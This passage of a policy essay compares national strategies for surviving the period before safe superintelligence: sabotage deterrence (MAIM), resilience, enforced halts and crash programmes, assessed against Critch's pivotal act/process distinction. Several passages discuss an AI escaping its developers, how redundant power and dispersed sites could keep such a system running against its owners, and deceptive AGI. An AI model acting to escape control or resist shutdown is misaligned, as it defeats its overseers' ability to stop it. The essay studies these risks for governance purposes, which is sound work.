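The timing of protection also affects how provocative it looks. A rival may attack if it sees that it will soon lose the chance. In the table's first row, where an attack works 70 per cent of the time, a rival has reason to strike before the protection is in place if it puts p at 60 per cent, but not if it puts p at 5 per cent. Governments that want to harden their data centres would therefore do better to start early and proceed gradually than to wait until a project seems close to success.

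Mazarr would combine protection with formal American and Chinese commitments not to attack each other's AI progress. The United States would also show restraint in using new AI capabilities, so that China had less reason to fear subjugation. This approach, which he calls "Resilient Equilibrium", also includes better intelligence and enough investment to avoid falling decisively behind.

Some of these elements conflict. Mazarr suggests hiding parts of the AI infrastructure, but a state can't show that a data centre is harmless while keeping its location secret. Stronger walls and spare power supplies are easier to combine with inspections. The *Analytical Evaluation Report* warns that Beijing might see even openly defensive measures as preparation to seek a technological monopoly. It accuses Frelinger and Mueller of assuming that Chinese leaders share RAND's idea of stability.

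Hendrycks and Khoja point out that spies and cyber commands routinely prepare to disrupt rivals' technology. Both sides of this dispute can use this point. It makes it hard for a government to reassure its rivals by promising restraint, but it also gives the government a strong reason to protect its data centres.

### If the lead really is decisive

The *Analytical Evaluation Report* identifies a recursive lead as the most important problem that Rideout leaves unresolved. Unlike nuclear weapons, AGI might improve itself. If a rival's systems improved faster than the defender could adapt, riding out the transition might only postpone defeat.

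Suppose a country needs 18 months to develop and deploy a countermeasure to each new weapon. If its rival introduces a new weapon every two years, the country is exposed to the latest one for 18 months and then has six months of relative safety. If the rival introduces one every three months, the country faces six weapons at a time that it cannot yet counter.

A country doesn't need to counter all of a rival's new weapons if it can still retaliate with nuclear weapons. As Pimpale describes it, a disarming strike would have to defeat every kind of nuclear force at once, so a country with several kinds could lose one and still deter an attack. Its priority would be to preserve its ability to retaliate, even if that left other weapons unanswered.

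If the rival could defeat all of the country's nuclear forces at once, resilience would fail, and the country might regret not having attacked earlier. To guard against this, the country could keep the means of sabotage in reserve, which would fit Frelinger and Mueller's wish to preserve leaders' options. But a visible reserve would make its promise of restraint less credible. It would also be hard to break a promise like Mazarr's at the last moment without confirming the rival's worst fears.

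The case for Rideout therefore depends on whether decisive leads are rare enough, compared with false alarms, to make waiting the better policy. Mueller says most of the argument applies to any very advanced AI, whether or not it is a single general system. That answers the critique's complaint that Rideout never defines AGI precisely, but the argument still depends on speed.

### If someone loses control

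Resilience would help with limited accidents. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports that participants in RAND's "Robot Insurgency" exercise considered it crucial to have rapid analysis of AI systems and cyberattacks, more resilient critical infrastructure, and a detailed response plan prepared before the crisis. A country with manual controls for its power stations and clean backups of its bank records could recover from a swarm of agents that would cripple a less prepared one. Mazarr expects many separate dangers of this kind and thinks they are more likely than a sudden shift of power between states.

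A secure second strike might not deter a superintelligence able to overpower every government. It deters rival governments because their leaders want to survive and have cities to lose. An AI that had escaped its developers might not care about surviving or have cities to lose, and it could attack both the country that built it and that country's rivals.

Some protective measures could also make such an AI harder to stop. Spare power supplies keep a data centre running even when its owner wants it off, and a system that can move between dispersed sites can survive the loss of several. A government would therefore need a reliable way to shut down all its own sites, secure enough that a foreign saboteur couldn't use it. Frelinger and Mueller want to protect American progress, so their strategy could reduce the chance of losing control of an AI mainly by making the race less urgent.

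Governments could also agree to hold back on AGI. A game-theoretic model in RAND's *Can AGI Rivals Hold Back?* suggests that fear of a shared catastrophe deters some cheating, but only detection can deter a state from cheating to reach AGI first. States would need domestic oversight, such as registers of computing power and audits of data centres, to prove they were complying. But the threat of punishment weakens as AGI seems to get closer, because less time remains to punish a cheat.

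Resilience could lengthen that time. If the losing state remained secure after its rival built AGI, it could still withhold trade, technology or cooperation if the rival had cheated. This would work only if the rival's government still controlled its AI.

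## Whether deterrence ends the acute risk period or postpones it

Hendrycks and colleagues write that the standoff under MAIM, in which states threaten one another's AI projects, is "not meant to persist for decades". In their sketch of a way out, AI spreads through the economy and makes countries richer, and leaders see more to gain from depending on one another. Tensions between states ease. States then allow a slow intelligence recursion under joint supervision, with a low tolerance for risk and a negotiated division of the benefits.

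In this account, the threat of sabotage holds off disaster during the acute risk period but does not end the period. Only the supervised recursion could do that, so the steps that lead to it matter a great deal.

### From the standoff to a supervised recursion

| Step | What Hendrycks and colleagues offer in support |
|---|---|
| States hold back from a recursion because they expect sabotage | Their main argument, with measures to keep the standoff stable |
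| States admit inspectors | An incentive, since openness makes an attack less likely |
| AI makes states richer without upsetting the balance between them | Policies on chips, law and automation, but no argument that the balance would hold |
| Wealth leads to détente | A statement that it could |
| Governments agree on a supervisor, an acceptable risk and a division of the benefits | A very low limit on risk, but no design for the supervisor |
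| People keep control of the recursion | Close human inspection, which would slow it greatly |
| Nobody can then cause a catastrophe with another AI | No discussion in their conclusion |

The steps further down the table have weaker support, and the step from wealth to détente is especially doubtful. During the 1970s détente, the United States and the Soviet Union signed arms treaties and traded large amounts of grain. But trade did not hold the relationship together. After Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan in December 1979, President Carter cut back the grain sales and asked the Senate to delay its vote on the latest treaty. Still, the two governments had already limited their missile defences by then, so even a short détente can be useful if states act quickly.

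The prosperity that is supposed to make leaders more cooperative could also make it harder for them to keep a recursion slow. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) examines how governments could lose their ability to restrain AI. He expects restraint to cause more immediate disruption as economies, armed forces and daily life come to rely on AI, and AI companies to gain political influence and lobby against limits.

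Hendrycks and his co-authors call controlling a recursion a "wicked problem", meaning one that nobody can define completely, that changes with each attempt to solve it, and whose solutions nobody can fully test in advance. They do not claim to know how to solve it. Going slowly would give supervisors time to notice trouble, but they would still have to know what to look for and how to correct it.

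A joint recursion could also make the standoff less stable as it advanced, because the partners would have the most reason to distrust one another near the end. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* uses the term "breakout time" for how long a country would need to advance secretly beyond the permitted level of AI. Once AI systems can automate AI research, this time may be very short even for a country with little computing power. Each stage of a supervised recursion would produce AI systems that are better at AI research, so a partner that left with a copy of the latest system could finish alone sooner than if it had left at an earlier stage.

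Hendrycks and Khoja set MAIM the more modest goal of holding until states have a form of deterrence that is easier to verify. This could be a stage on the way to a joint recursion, but if states stopped there, they would still have to deter one another every year.

### Fewer chips each year

Sabotage is a workable threat partly because advanced AI projects are large. Better algorithms make them smaller every year, and so easier to hide.

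Suppose that a project now needs 100,000 chips to train a model capable of a recursion, and that the computing power required falls by a factor of r each year. If training takes the same length of time, then after t years the project needs

100,000 / rᵗ chips.

| Yearly fall in the computing power needed | After 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 67,000 | 30,000 | 13,000 |
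| Threefold | 33,000 | 3,700 | 400 |
| Sixfold | 17,000 | 460 | 13 |
| 60-fold | 1,700 | Fewer than 1 | Fewer than 1 |

At the threefold rate, the project needs about 400 chips after five years. They would draw roughly 290 kilowatts before cooling, which would be hard for a satellite or an electricity company to notice. At the sixfold rate, it needs about 13 chips, fewer than the 16 that the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would let anyone keep without monitoring. The first row uses an invented rate for a world that managed to slow research into better algorithms, and even there the number of chips needed falls by almost nine tenths in five years.

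Computing power also gets cheaper. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) estimates that computing power per dollar improves about 1.5-fold a year over the long run. Combined with a threefold improvement in algorithms each year, this cuts the cost of training 4.5-fold a year. At 2025 prices, 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips cost about $3.1 billion. After five years at this rate, the hardware for an equally capable project would cost about $1.7 million, which is within reach of many companies and some criminal groups.

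Nobody knows how fast algorithmic efficiency improves, and estimates vary widely. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) cites an earlier finding that efficiency doubled every eight months, or rose 2.83-fold a year. *From AGI to ASI* uses a threefold improvement in its own calculation and cites a newer estimate of about sixfold. Barnett gives a range from threefold to 60-fold. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) also estimates how much more capable models become each year when developers use a fixed amount of computing power. These estimates range from 0.1 to 1.6 units on the paper's capability scale, with a median of about 0.4.

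Projecting any of these rates five years ahead is also uncertain. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* suggests that much of the measured improvement came from growth in the computing power used, about 4.1-fold a year for notable models, rather than from a steady supply of new ideas. If an innovation saves much more in a huge training run than in a small one, a hidden project with 400 chips would not get the full saving. A standoff might also slow progress by preventing some of the large experiments researchers learn from, though AI that helps with research could speed it up. The starting figure of 100,000 is a guess, because nobody has yet carried out a full recursion.

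A small project would also have fewer chips to run its AI researchers on. Even if 400 chips were enough to train the model, the recursion would probably be slower than it would be with 100,000. A small project would therefore be less likely to overtake a great power and dominate it. The slower pace gives less protection against loss of control, because a system can escape its developers even if their country isn't ahead. As projects shrink, MAIM could still prevent dominance for some time after it can no longer prevent a catastrophic accident.

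Hendrycks and his co-authors say that AI inspectors could help in "the far future", when AI development needs less computing power or is less centralised. At the threefold rate, that future could be only a few years away.

### Other ways the standoff could weaken

States might have less time to respond even if dangerous projects stayed large. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, two countries pause their most advanced work but keep installing chips. If the trailing country secretly starts advancing on the first day, it needs 12 months to catch up with the leader. Because it has more chips later, it needs 8.6 months if it starts after one year and 5.7 months if it starts after two. In the main example, the agreement stops being worthwhile for both countries when this time falls below about 6.9 months, which happens 18.9 months into the pause. The example concerns a negotiated pause, but growth in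 computing power would also shorten the time available for sabotage.

States may also run out of ways to sabotage each other. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* raises the possibility that each attack uses up a method, because the victim repairs the weakness it exploited. If defenders fix weaknesses faster than attackers find new ones, the threat of sabotage fades after a few years of attacks. The threat would last longer if no state had to carry it out.

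#### Hidden projects

A government that expects limits on AI has reason to stockpile chips before the limits take effect. According to Barnett, it might also refuse to let anyone count the chips in its military data centres. Developers are learning to spread training over many separate sites, so a state might eventually train a dangerous model on clusters that each look harmless. Even if two rivals kept their promises, they might then be unable to prove it to each other.

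#### More states

The United States and China are far ahead of other countries in AI, which keeps the standoff fairly simple. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each state able to start a recursion has a 2 per cent chance each year of starting one that nobody stops. The chance of at least one such recursion in ten years is then about 33 per cent with two capable states and about 80 per cent with eight. Most AI chips are in American data centres, but Barnett points out that the absolute number in smaller countries is growing quickly.

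The spread of nuclear weapons would make deterrence harder. Two states had them in 1950 and nine have them now. A state that can answer a missile strike with nuclear weapons has much less to fear from a threat to bomb its data centres, so rivals could deter each new nuclear power only by milder sabotage.

#### Changes of government

Deterrence would fail if a new president considered superintelligence a fantasy or decided that China was bluffing. Treaties give only limited protection against this. Hendrycks and his co-authors cite the Open Skies Treaty as an example of useful openness between rivals, but the United States left it in 2020 and Russia in 2021. A war between the United States and China would be worse, since it would end most talks about AI and give both sides a stronger reason to build superintelligence.

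#### Losses that states cannot reverse

Barnett sorts these changes by how easily governments could undo them. They could persuade a state that refuses inspections to change its mind, and they could recover widely spread chips, though with great difficulty. But it is almost impossible to make people forget a better algorithm, or to prove that every copy of a dangerous model is gone. Training such a model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, while running it takes only a few. A standoff therefore tends to weaken in ways that are hard to reverse. If states let it lapse for two years and then restored it, they would still have to deal with everything researchers had discovered in the meantime.

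Barnett adds that there is no clear point of no return. Nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, and nobody knows before training a model what it will be able to do, so a government could lose the ability to restrain AI without noticing.

### What the extra years are for

A temporary standoff could still be enough if it holds off the danger until people are ready. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect advances in hardware and algorithms to make any deterrence regime temporary, but they think it would give researchers more time to solve the most important technical problems.

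The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that writes detailed scenarios about AI, builds on the same idea in *AI 2040*, which describes what the group thinks governments should do and calls it Plan A. In the scenario, the United States and China make a deal in 2029, pause development in 2035 when AI matches the best human experts, and restart in 2040. Their actions delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the researchers do not think people can prevent superintelligence, only slow it down so that the world is ready. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* describes the plan as an arms control deal that gives each country time to become confident in its systems without worrying that the other is cutting corners.

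*Agreements Have a Clock* gives a rough idea of how much such time could reduce the risk. In its illustrative model, the probability of a global catastrophe is 80 per cent if both countries race. If both pause but continue their safety research, it falls to 27 per cent with a one-year pause, 7 per cent with two years and 1.5 per cent with four. Pausing helps so much because the model assumes that a year of safety research reduces the danger from every later level of capability to about 36 per cent of what it would have been.

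However, these results also assume that the first country to complete its development ends the danger from both, for instance by intervening to protect everyone. If the other country continues its own project instead, the probability of catastrophe after a two-year pause is 79 per cent rather than 7, so almost all of the pause's value comes from what somebody does afterwards.

There are several things that people could do with the time, and none of them follows automatically from a threat of sabotage.

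**Solving alignment.** A state can satisfy its rivals by not racing and still spend nothing on alignment. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* warns that even if the United States and China credibly promised not to dominate each other, they might rush to superintelligence for economic reasons and lose control of it. If alignment were solved, every developer able to build a dangerous system would also have to use the solution, including those who would rather save the expense.

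Better inspections could replace threats based on guesswork, and cheaper ones could make an agreement last longer. In the example from *Agreements Have a Clock*, halving the cost of monitoring means that both countries benefit from the agreement for 31.8 months instead of 18.9. Even the longer period is only about half of the five-year pause in Plan A. Inspectors would also have to keep up with people finding ways to use fewer chips.

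A temporary arrangement can become permanent if states find it useful. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970 for a term of 25 years, and in 1995 its members extended it indefinitely. An institution for AI would need inspectors, money and legal authority that did not depend on two particular leaders. Plan A would also change who holds power. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, describes a decade in which states spread the technology's power widely and keep their choices reversible.

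A plan that needs a fixed number of years is riskier than one that can continue for as long as necessary. Anyone who intends to restart in 2040 assumes that researchers will have finished by then, and predictions about when people will solve a new kind of problem are often wrong. A moratorium with no fixed end, such as MIRI proposes, avoids that assumption but has to last longer as the standoff weakens. An ageing leader or a public waiting for new medicines may also want to restart early, even if no rival is close behind.

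### The comparison with nuclear deterrence

Nuclear deterrence has outlasted many governments and several severe crises. No nuclear power has used its weapons in war since 1945, and fear of retaliation is probably part of the reason. But the weapons still exist, so nuclear war remains possible.

The record of avoiding nuclear war is also weaker evidence of safety than it looks. If the risk of nuclear war had been 1 per cent in every year since the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949, there would still have been about a 46 per cent chance of getting through all 77 years without one. Moderate luck could therefore also explain the record.

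Hendrycks and Khoja do not claim that MAIM could last this long, and it would not have to. A standoff with a 5 per cent chance of failing each year would have about a 79 per cent chance of failing within 30 years, but only about a 23 per cent chance within five. This is a good argument for using an unreliable standoff to gain time, provided that something is ready to replace it.

MAIM is harder to sustain over time than nuclear deterrence. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* describes a nuclear power that waits behind a credible threat of retaliation as preserving the status quo. Under MAIM, the status quo changes even while states wait, because algorithms keep improving. Nuclear weapons, by contrast, still require uranium or plutonium, which are difficult to produce, and no known discovery has cut the amount required threefold every year. If the yearly chance that MAIM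 fails started at 2 per cent and doubled each year, it would have about an even chance of failing within five years.

### When the period would be over

A quiet year would not show that the acute risk period had ended. Governments could reasonably say that it had if four conditions held:

- A group that used the best chips and methods it could get to build a dangerous AI would fail, or others would stop it before the harm became irreversible.
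- The protection worked against the strongest states too, including whoever ran the protection.
- It would survive a change of government, the departure of any one state and several more years of technical progress.
- People had tested it, for example by having independent teams try to hide a project or defeat the safeguards.

A MAIM standoff could meet the first condition for a while but would have trouble meeting the third. A successful joint recursion might meet all four if its supervisors kept control and used the resulting AI to detect or contain dangerous systems elsewhere. If they produced a safe superintelligence but did nothing about other projects, the acute risk period would continue. An inspection system could also end the period without superintelligence if inspectors could always find and stop a project well before it finished. Better defences could end it too, if they made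 a rogue AI survivable, but *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* doubts this because those defences would have to work against every weapon such an AI might use.

No protection is certain to work, so governments would have to decide how much risk to accept, and they should count the risk in all future years as well as the present one. If the chance of catastrophe stays at 2 per cent a year, the cumulative risk reaches 64 per cent after 50 years. If it starts at 2 per cent and halves every year, the total never reaches 4 per cent.

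## Are these pivotal acts, pivotal processes or something between

Under the strict definition, a plan is pivotal only if it ends the acute risk period, whether one actor imposes that result (a pivotal act) or many actors reach it in steps (a pivotal process).

Andrew Critch drew this distinction in 2022, before the five proposals were published, so applying it to them extends his test to new cases. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* makes a related comparison between a halt, threats of sabotage, and a "US National Project" that combines Aschenbrenner's and Amodei's plans. It lists international legitimacy as an advantage of the halt, breaking international norms as a drawback of the national project, and the small amount of cooperation needed as an attraction of sabotage.

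The table applies the four questions about deciding, consent, lasting protection and failure to each proposal.

| Proposal | Who decides? | Do those affected consent? | Does the danger end? | What if it fails halfway? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National crash programme | The leading state's government | No. Rivals hear the terms after they have lost | Only if the winner controls its AI and can stop every rival for good | A rival attacks first, or the AI escapes control |
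| Coalition lead | Mainly Washington and American companies | Early members do. The last to join have little choice | Not while the contest continues | The lead disappears and China has armed in response |
| MAIM | Any state able to sabotage a project | No | No, it gains some years | Sabotage leads to war, or the project succeeds anyway |
| Enforced halt | Washington and Beijing set the rules, and any member may use force | Members do. States outside do not | Only if people use the time to make AI safe, or can keep the halt going | A hidden project overtakes those who stopped |
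| Resilience | Each government, company and public service | Mostly, since nobody forces a rival to stop | No, but some disasters do less harm | The country faces a breakthrough it cannot withstand |

### A state in the laboratory's place

Aschenbrenner's crash programme comes closest to a pivotal act, because one government would stop everyone else from building superintelligence. Critch's *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (2022) sets out much the same argument for a laboratory, accepting its two premises but rejecting its conclusion. The premises are that AGI could cause human extinction and that, if the first group to build it safely lets other projects continue, one of them will probably build an unsafe one. The conclusion is that the first group should use its AGI to destroy the others' hardware.

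Aschenbrenner's last step would be hard to tell apart from what Critch calls a forcible shutdown. The losers would receive benefits in return for accepting a nonproliferation regime, but the offer would come from a state that could disarm them. Critch counts threats as force, and one of his examples is a group that demonstrates a powerful weapon and then bargains with its competitors to stop "or else".

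A nonproliferation regime is an act because one actor decides throughout, even though the winner would have to police it for decades. Burning all GPUs is an act for the same reason, and it would also require decades of policing.

The narrower plan of the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission is not pivotal. Congress would pay for a project to acquire AGI, but even if it succeeded completely, other countries could still build a dangerous AI the following year. Aschenbrenner's version would also not be pivotal if a lead in AI could not overcome a rival's nuclear deterrent.

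Amodei's coalition would begin like a pivotal process, because the first countries could freely refuse to join, but it would end more like a pivotal act, because the last countries could not. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* treats his plan and Aschenbrenner's as one scenario, which captures the outcome they share but omits this difference in how countries come to accept it. Anthropic's more recent version is less like a process, because every leading developer would be American. It is also no longer pivotal, because Anthropic expects the contest to continue with no definite end.

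### A halt that rests on force

The enforced halt resembles the immune system that Critch describes in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, because each government would carry out its part on its own territory. Governments could also start with joint declarations and add obligations later, which fits Critch's preference for piecemeal change.

The threat of bombing does not rule this reading out. Critch wants humanity to develop ways to destroy hardware in emergencies, such as "an irresponsible nation developing AGI unsafely". He objects to AI developers being the ones who plan to build such weapons.

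One reader of *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* asked what the immune system would do if it were in the United States and the rogue AI seemed to be in China or Russia. The reader thought an emitter able to reach that far would amount to a missile. MIRI's draft agreement has rules for such a case, including a duty to try milder measures first except in an emergency. An attack on a signatory would enforce limits that its own government had accepted, but a state that never signed could suffer the same attack.

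The halt is a process backed by force for its members, but it is much closer to a joint pivotal act by two superpowers for the states that refuse. Critch's test depends on whether one institution imposes the outcome. A halt run by Washington and Beijing passes because two governments impose it, but the states that refuse have no more choice than they would if only one did.

Whether the halt is pivotal depends on what follows it. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* favours the halt over the other scenarios but lists "not a complete strategy" among the halt's drawbacks. A ten-year halt could be the first part of a pivotal process if researchers used the time to learn how to build AI safely.

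### Many vetoes, each used alone

MAIM resembles a pivotal process because no single state controls the outcome. The United States, China and perhaps Russia could each stop another's bid for dominance. It resembles a pivotal act because each state would decide alone to sabotage a project in a rival's territory, without the rival's consent. States under MAIM share only the ability to stop one another, whereas the participants in Critch's immune system build a protection together.

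MAIM is also not pivotal, because its supporters expect it to last some years and then be replaced. It is best described as a set of separate vetoes that gain time.

Separate vetoes have a drawback that a joint decision would avoid. Imagine three states watching a project in a fourth. If the project is harmless, each has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly deciding to attack it. If it is dangerous, each has a 60 per cent chance of recognising this and deciding to attack. The table shows how often an attack would happen under three rules, assuming the states judge independently.

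| Who must favour an attack | Attack on a harmless project | Attack on a dangerous project |
|---|---|---|
| Any one state | 27% | 94% |
| Any two of the three | 3% | 65% |
| All three | 0.1% | 22% |

Under MAIM, any one of the three states can attack without the others' agreement. They rarely miss a dangerous project, but they attack more than a quarter of the harmless ones. If all three had to agree, they would almost never attack a harmless project, but they would let most of the dangerous ones finish. The two rules' results would differ less in practice because real states would not judge independently. Their analysts look at similar satellite pictures and may make the same mistake.

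MIRI's draft would let any member with credible evidence use force without a vote, which is again the first rule. It relies on inspectors to improve each state's evidence. If they reduced each state's chance of a false alarm from 10 to 2 per cent, the chance that any of them would attack a harmless project would fall from 27 to about 6 per cent. The halt may therefore differ from MAIM more in the quality of the evidence than in who orders an attack.

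The two could also merge. Hendrycks and Khoja call deterrence "an organic pathway toward cooperation". *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* suggests that believable promises of non-aggression, or a way to share AI's benefits, might help states move from threats to a verified agreement. If they did, MAIM would have been the first stage of a pivotal process, though some participants would have joined under threat.

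### Resilience without a pivot

Resilience spreads the work more widely than any other proposal. According to RAND, building an advantage in resilience can involve action at several levels, not only national policy. A power company or a hospital can prepare for attacks without asking a foreign government for anything. RAND also thinks even a modest advantage in resilience could let a company or country that lost the sprint to advanced AI pull ahead later.

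Resilience is a process in Critch's sense, but it is unlikely to be pivotal. Even if a country withstood a rival's breakthrough, someone could still build an AI that nobody controls. Resilience would end the acute risk period only if the defences could contain that AI too.

Leaving every project alone also respects consent less than it first appears to. Nobody forces a developer to stop, but a developer that risks losing control of superintelligence imposes that risk on billions of people who never agreed to it.

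### Who is coercing whom?

Rehman and his RAND colleagues called the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja replied that the bid for dominance is the act of aggression, and that threatening sabotage in response is self-defence and can be a proportionate way to keep some balance of power.

Rehman and his colleagues are describing MAIM's method, in which one state decides what another may build and threatens to harm it if it disobeys. That is coercive whatever the reason, just as a householder who threatens a burglar is coercing the burglar. Their point shows that MAIM cannot be said to have its targets' consent, but not that the threat is wrong.

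Hendrycks and Khoja's justification for threatening sabotage is most convincing when a rival has begun a recursion in order to dominate everyone else. They also give a reason that applies whatever the rival intends. A state that loses control of its AI endangers even its allies, so a peaceful project could justify a threat too. But a government that runs its own recursion while threatening to sabotage others can't rely on this second reason, because it is creating the same danger.

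Supporters of MAIM have sometimes described aims that go beyond self-defence. *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI* says that states "may preventively sabotage competing AI projects", and a project can compete without being a bid for dominance. In Time, MAIM's originators presented it as a framework "designed to maintain strategic advantage" as well as to prevent escalation. If a leading state sabotaged its rivals to stay ahead, they would have good reason to call that aggression.

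Hendrycks and Khoja call these attacks preemption, which answers an imminent threat, while Mazarr calls them preventive war, which answers a threat that may appear later. The classic standard for preemption comes from a dispute over the *Caroline*, an American steamer that British forces destroyed in 1837 because it was supplying rebels in Canada. Daniel Webster, the US secretary of state, wrote that the need for self-defence had to be "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means". Attacking a recursion that was weeks from producing a superweapon might meet that standard, but attacking a large data centre under construction would not. When Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, before it had started operating, the UN Security Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned the attack.

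Hendrycks and Khoja expect attitudes to change as officials come to understand the danger, and point out that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. They may be right, but predicting that governments will one day accept an attack does not make it legitimate today.

They also accept that deterrence could pressure reluctant states into arrangements that benefit both sides. *Coercive Cooperation* similarly uses its title to mean pressure that moves an adversary towards an outcome in which both win. It lists three obstacles to leaving an arms race: governments may not see that cooperation is feasible, their institutions are set up to defeat an opponent, and each fears that the other will exploit any concession. A threat to its data centres might force a defence ministry to reconsider its plans, which would help with the second obstacle, but the threat would probably also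 increase the fear of being exploited.

Both sides of the dispute can be right, because a bid for dominance may be aggression and the threat against it may be both coercive and justified. Even if the threat is justified, MAIM is not a pivotal process, because the state that carries out the threat acts alone.

### What changes when the actor is a state

A laboratory that destroys the chips in a competitor's data centre commits a crime, whereas a legislature can close that data centre by law, compensate the owner, and answer to courts and voters for the decision. This authority stops at the border, so a state needs another justification to attack a data centre abroad. Unlike a laboratory, the country attacked may also be able to retaliate with nuclear weapons.

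States need less help from AI than a laboratory would. One reader of *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* suggested that political ability can partly replace technical ability. Someone with a perfectly aligned superhuman AI would need no political support, while someone who ruled the world would need no AI. Great powers lie between these extremes and can do much of the work by ordinary means, so they can avoid the risk that worries Critch, which is that an AGI sent to destroy other people's hardware might be deceptive or misaligned. That risk still applies to a crash programme that relies on superintelligence to dominate rivals, but much less to a halt or to MAIM.

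A reply to that reader linked political ability to preserving consent and coordination, and technical ability to acting alone. This is reasonable for a laboratory, whose political ability is mostly persuasion. A state also has an army, so greater political ability can make it easier for the state to ignore consent.

#### Critch's objections at the scale of states

Critch names an irresponsible nation as a possible target, but he directs his objections at AI developers. Whether they also apply to governments depends on the objection.

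His objections about racing and fear apply fully here, because a government that plans to shut down its competitors frightens other governments, which can respond with military force. They apply most to the crash programme. They apply less to MAIM if a state can stay safe by not starting a recursion, but for that the state must know what would provoke an attack and trust its rivals not to attack otherwise. A halt frightens its members less because they can inspect one another.

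Critch also expects a team with a powerful technology to feel pressure to use it quickly, before competitors can stop the team or defend themselves. The United States dropped an atomic bomb on Hiroshima three weeks after its first nuclear test. After Nagasaki, it did not use the weapon again during its four-year monopoly, so states can resist this pressure. The pressure would be harder to resist if the lead might last only a few months.

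The objection about distrust inside the team is weaker for armed forces than for a laboratory. Critch thinks an "us against the world" attitude is hard to maintain as people join and leave. Security clearances and military discipline have helped missile crews and intelligence agencies stay prepared to attack the same rivals for decades. Even so, in 2013 Edward Snowden, a National Security Agency contractor, gave journalists a huge number of the agency's secret files. A crash programme would also have to recruit researchers from AI companies, and some of them would object to its purpose.

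Distrust outside the team matters too, but mostly among allies. Washington and Beijing already spy on each other, so a hostile plan would destroy less goodwill between them. The Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea supply what an American project needs, and their governments might hesitate to support a plan to dominate the world.

Secrecy makes several of these problems worse. Critch expects a laboratory's intentions to leak as its employees move to other companies. A government can classify a project and prosecute leakers, which may delay a rival's alarm. But the rival then has less evidence that the project is limited or harmless, and a wrong guess by a nuclear-armed rival could be disastrous.

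Critch's alternative to a pivotal act is harder for states to use than for companies. He advises a company with surprising capabilities to demonstrate them to neutral and influential outsiders, who can then help regulate the technology. A company can turn to its government, but the United States and China have no authority above them that could regulate both, and each can veto a resolution of the UN Security Council. The closest equivalent to influential outsiders may be the countries that make chips, memory and chipmaking machines, but they are hardly neutral because most are American allies or depend on American protection.
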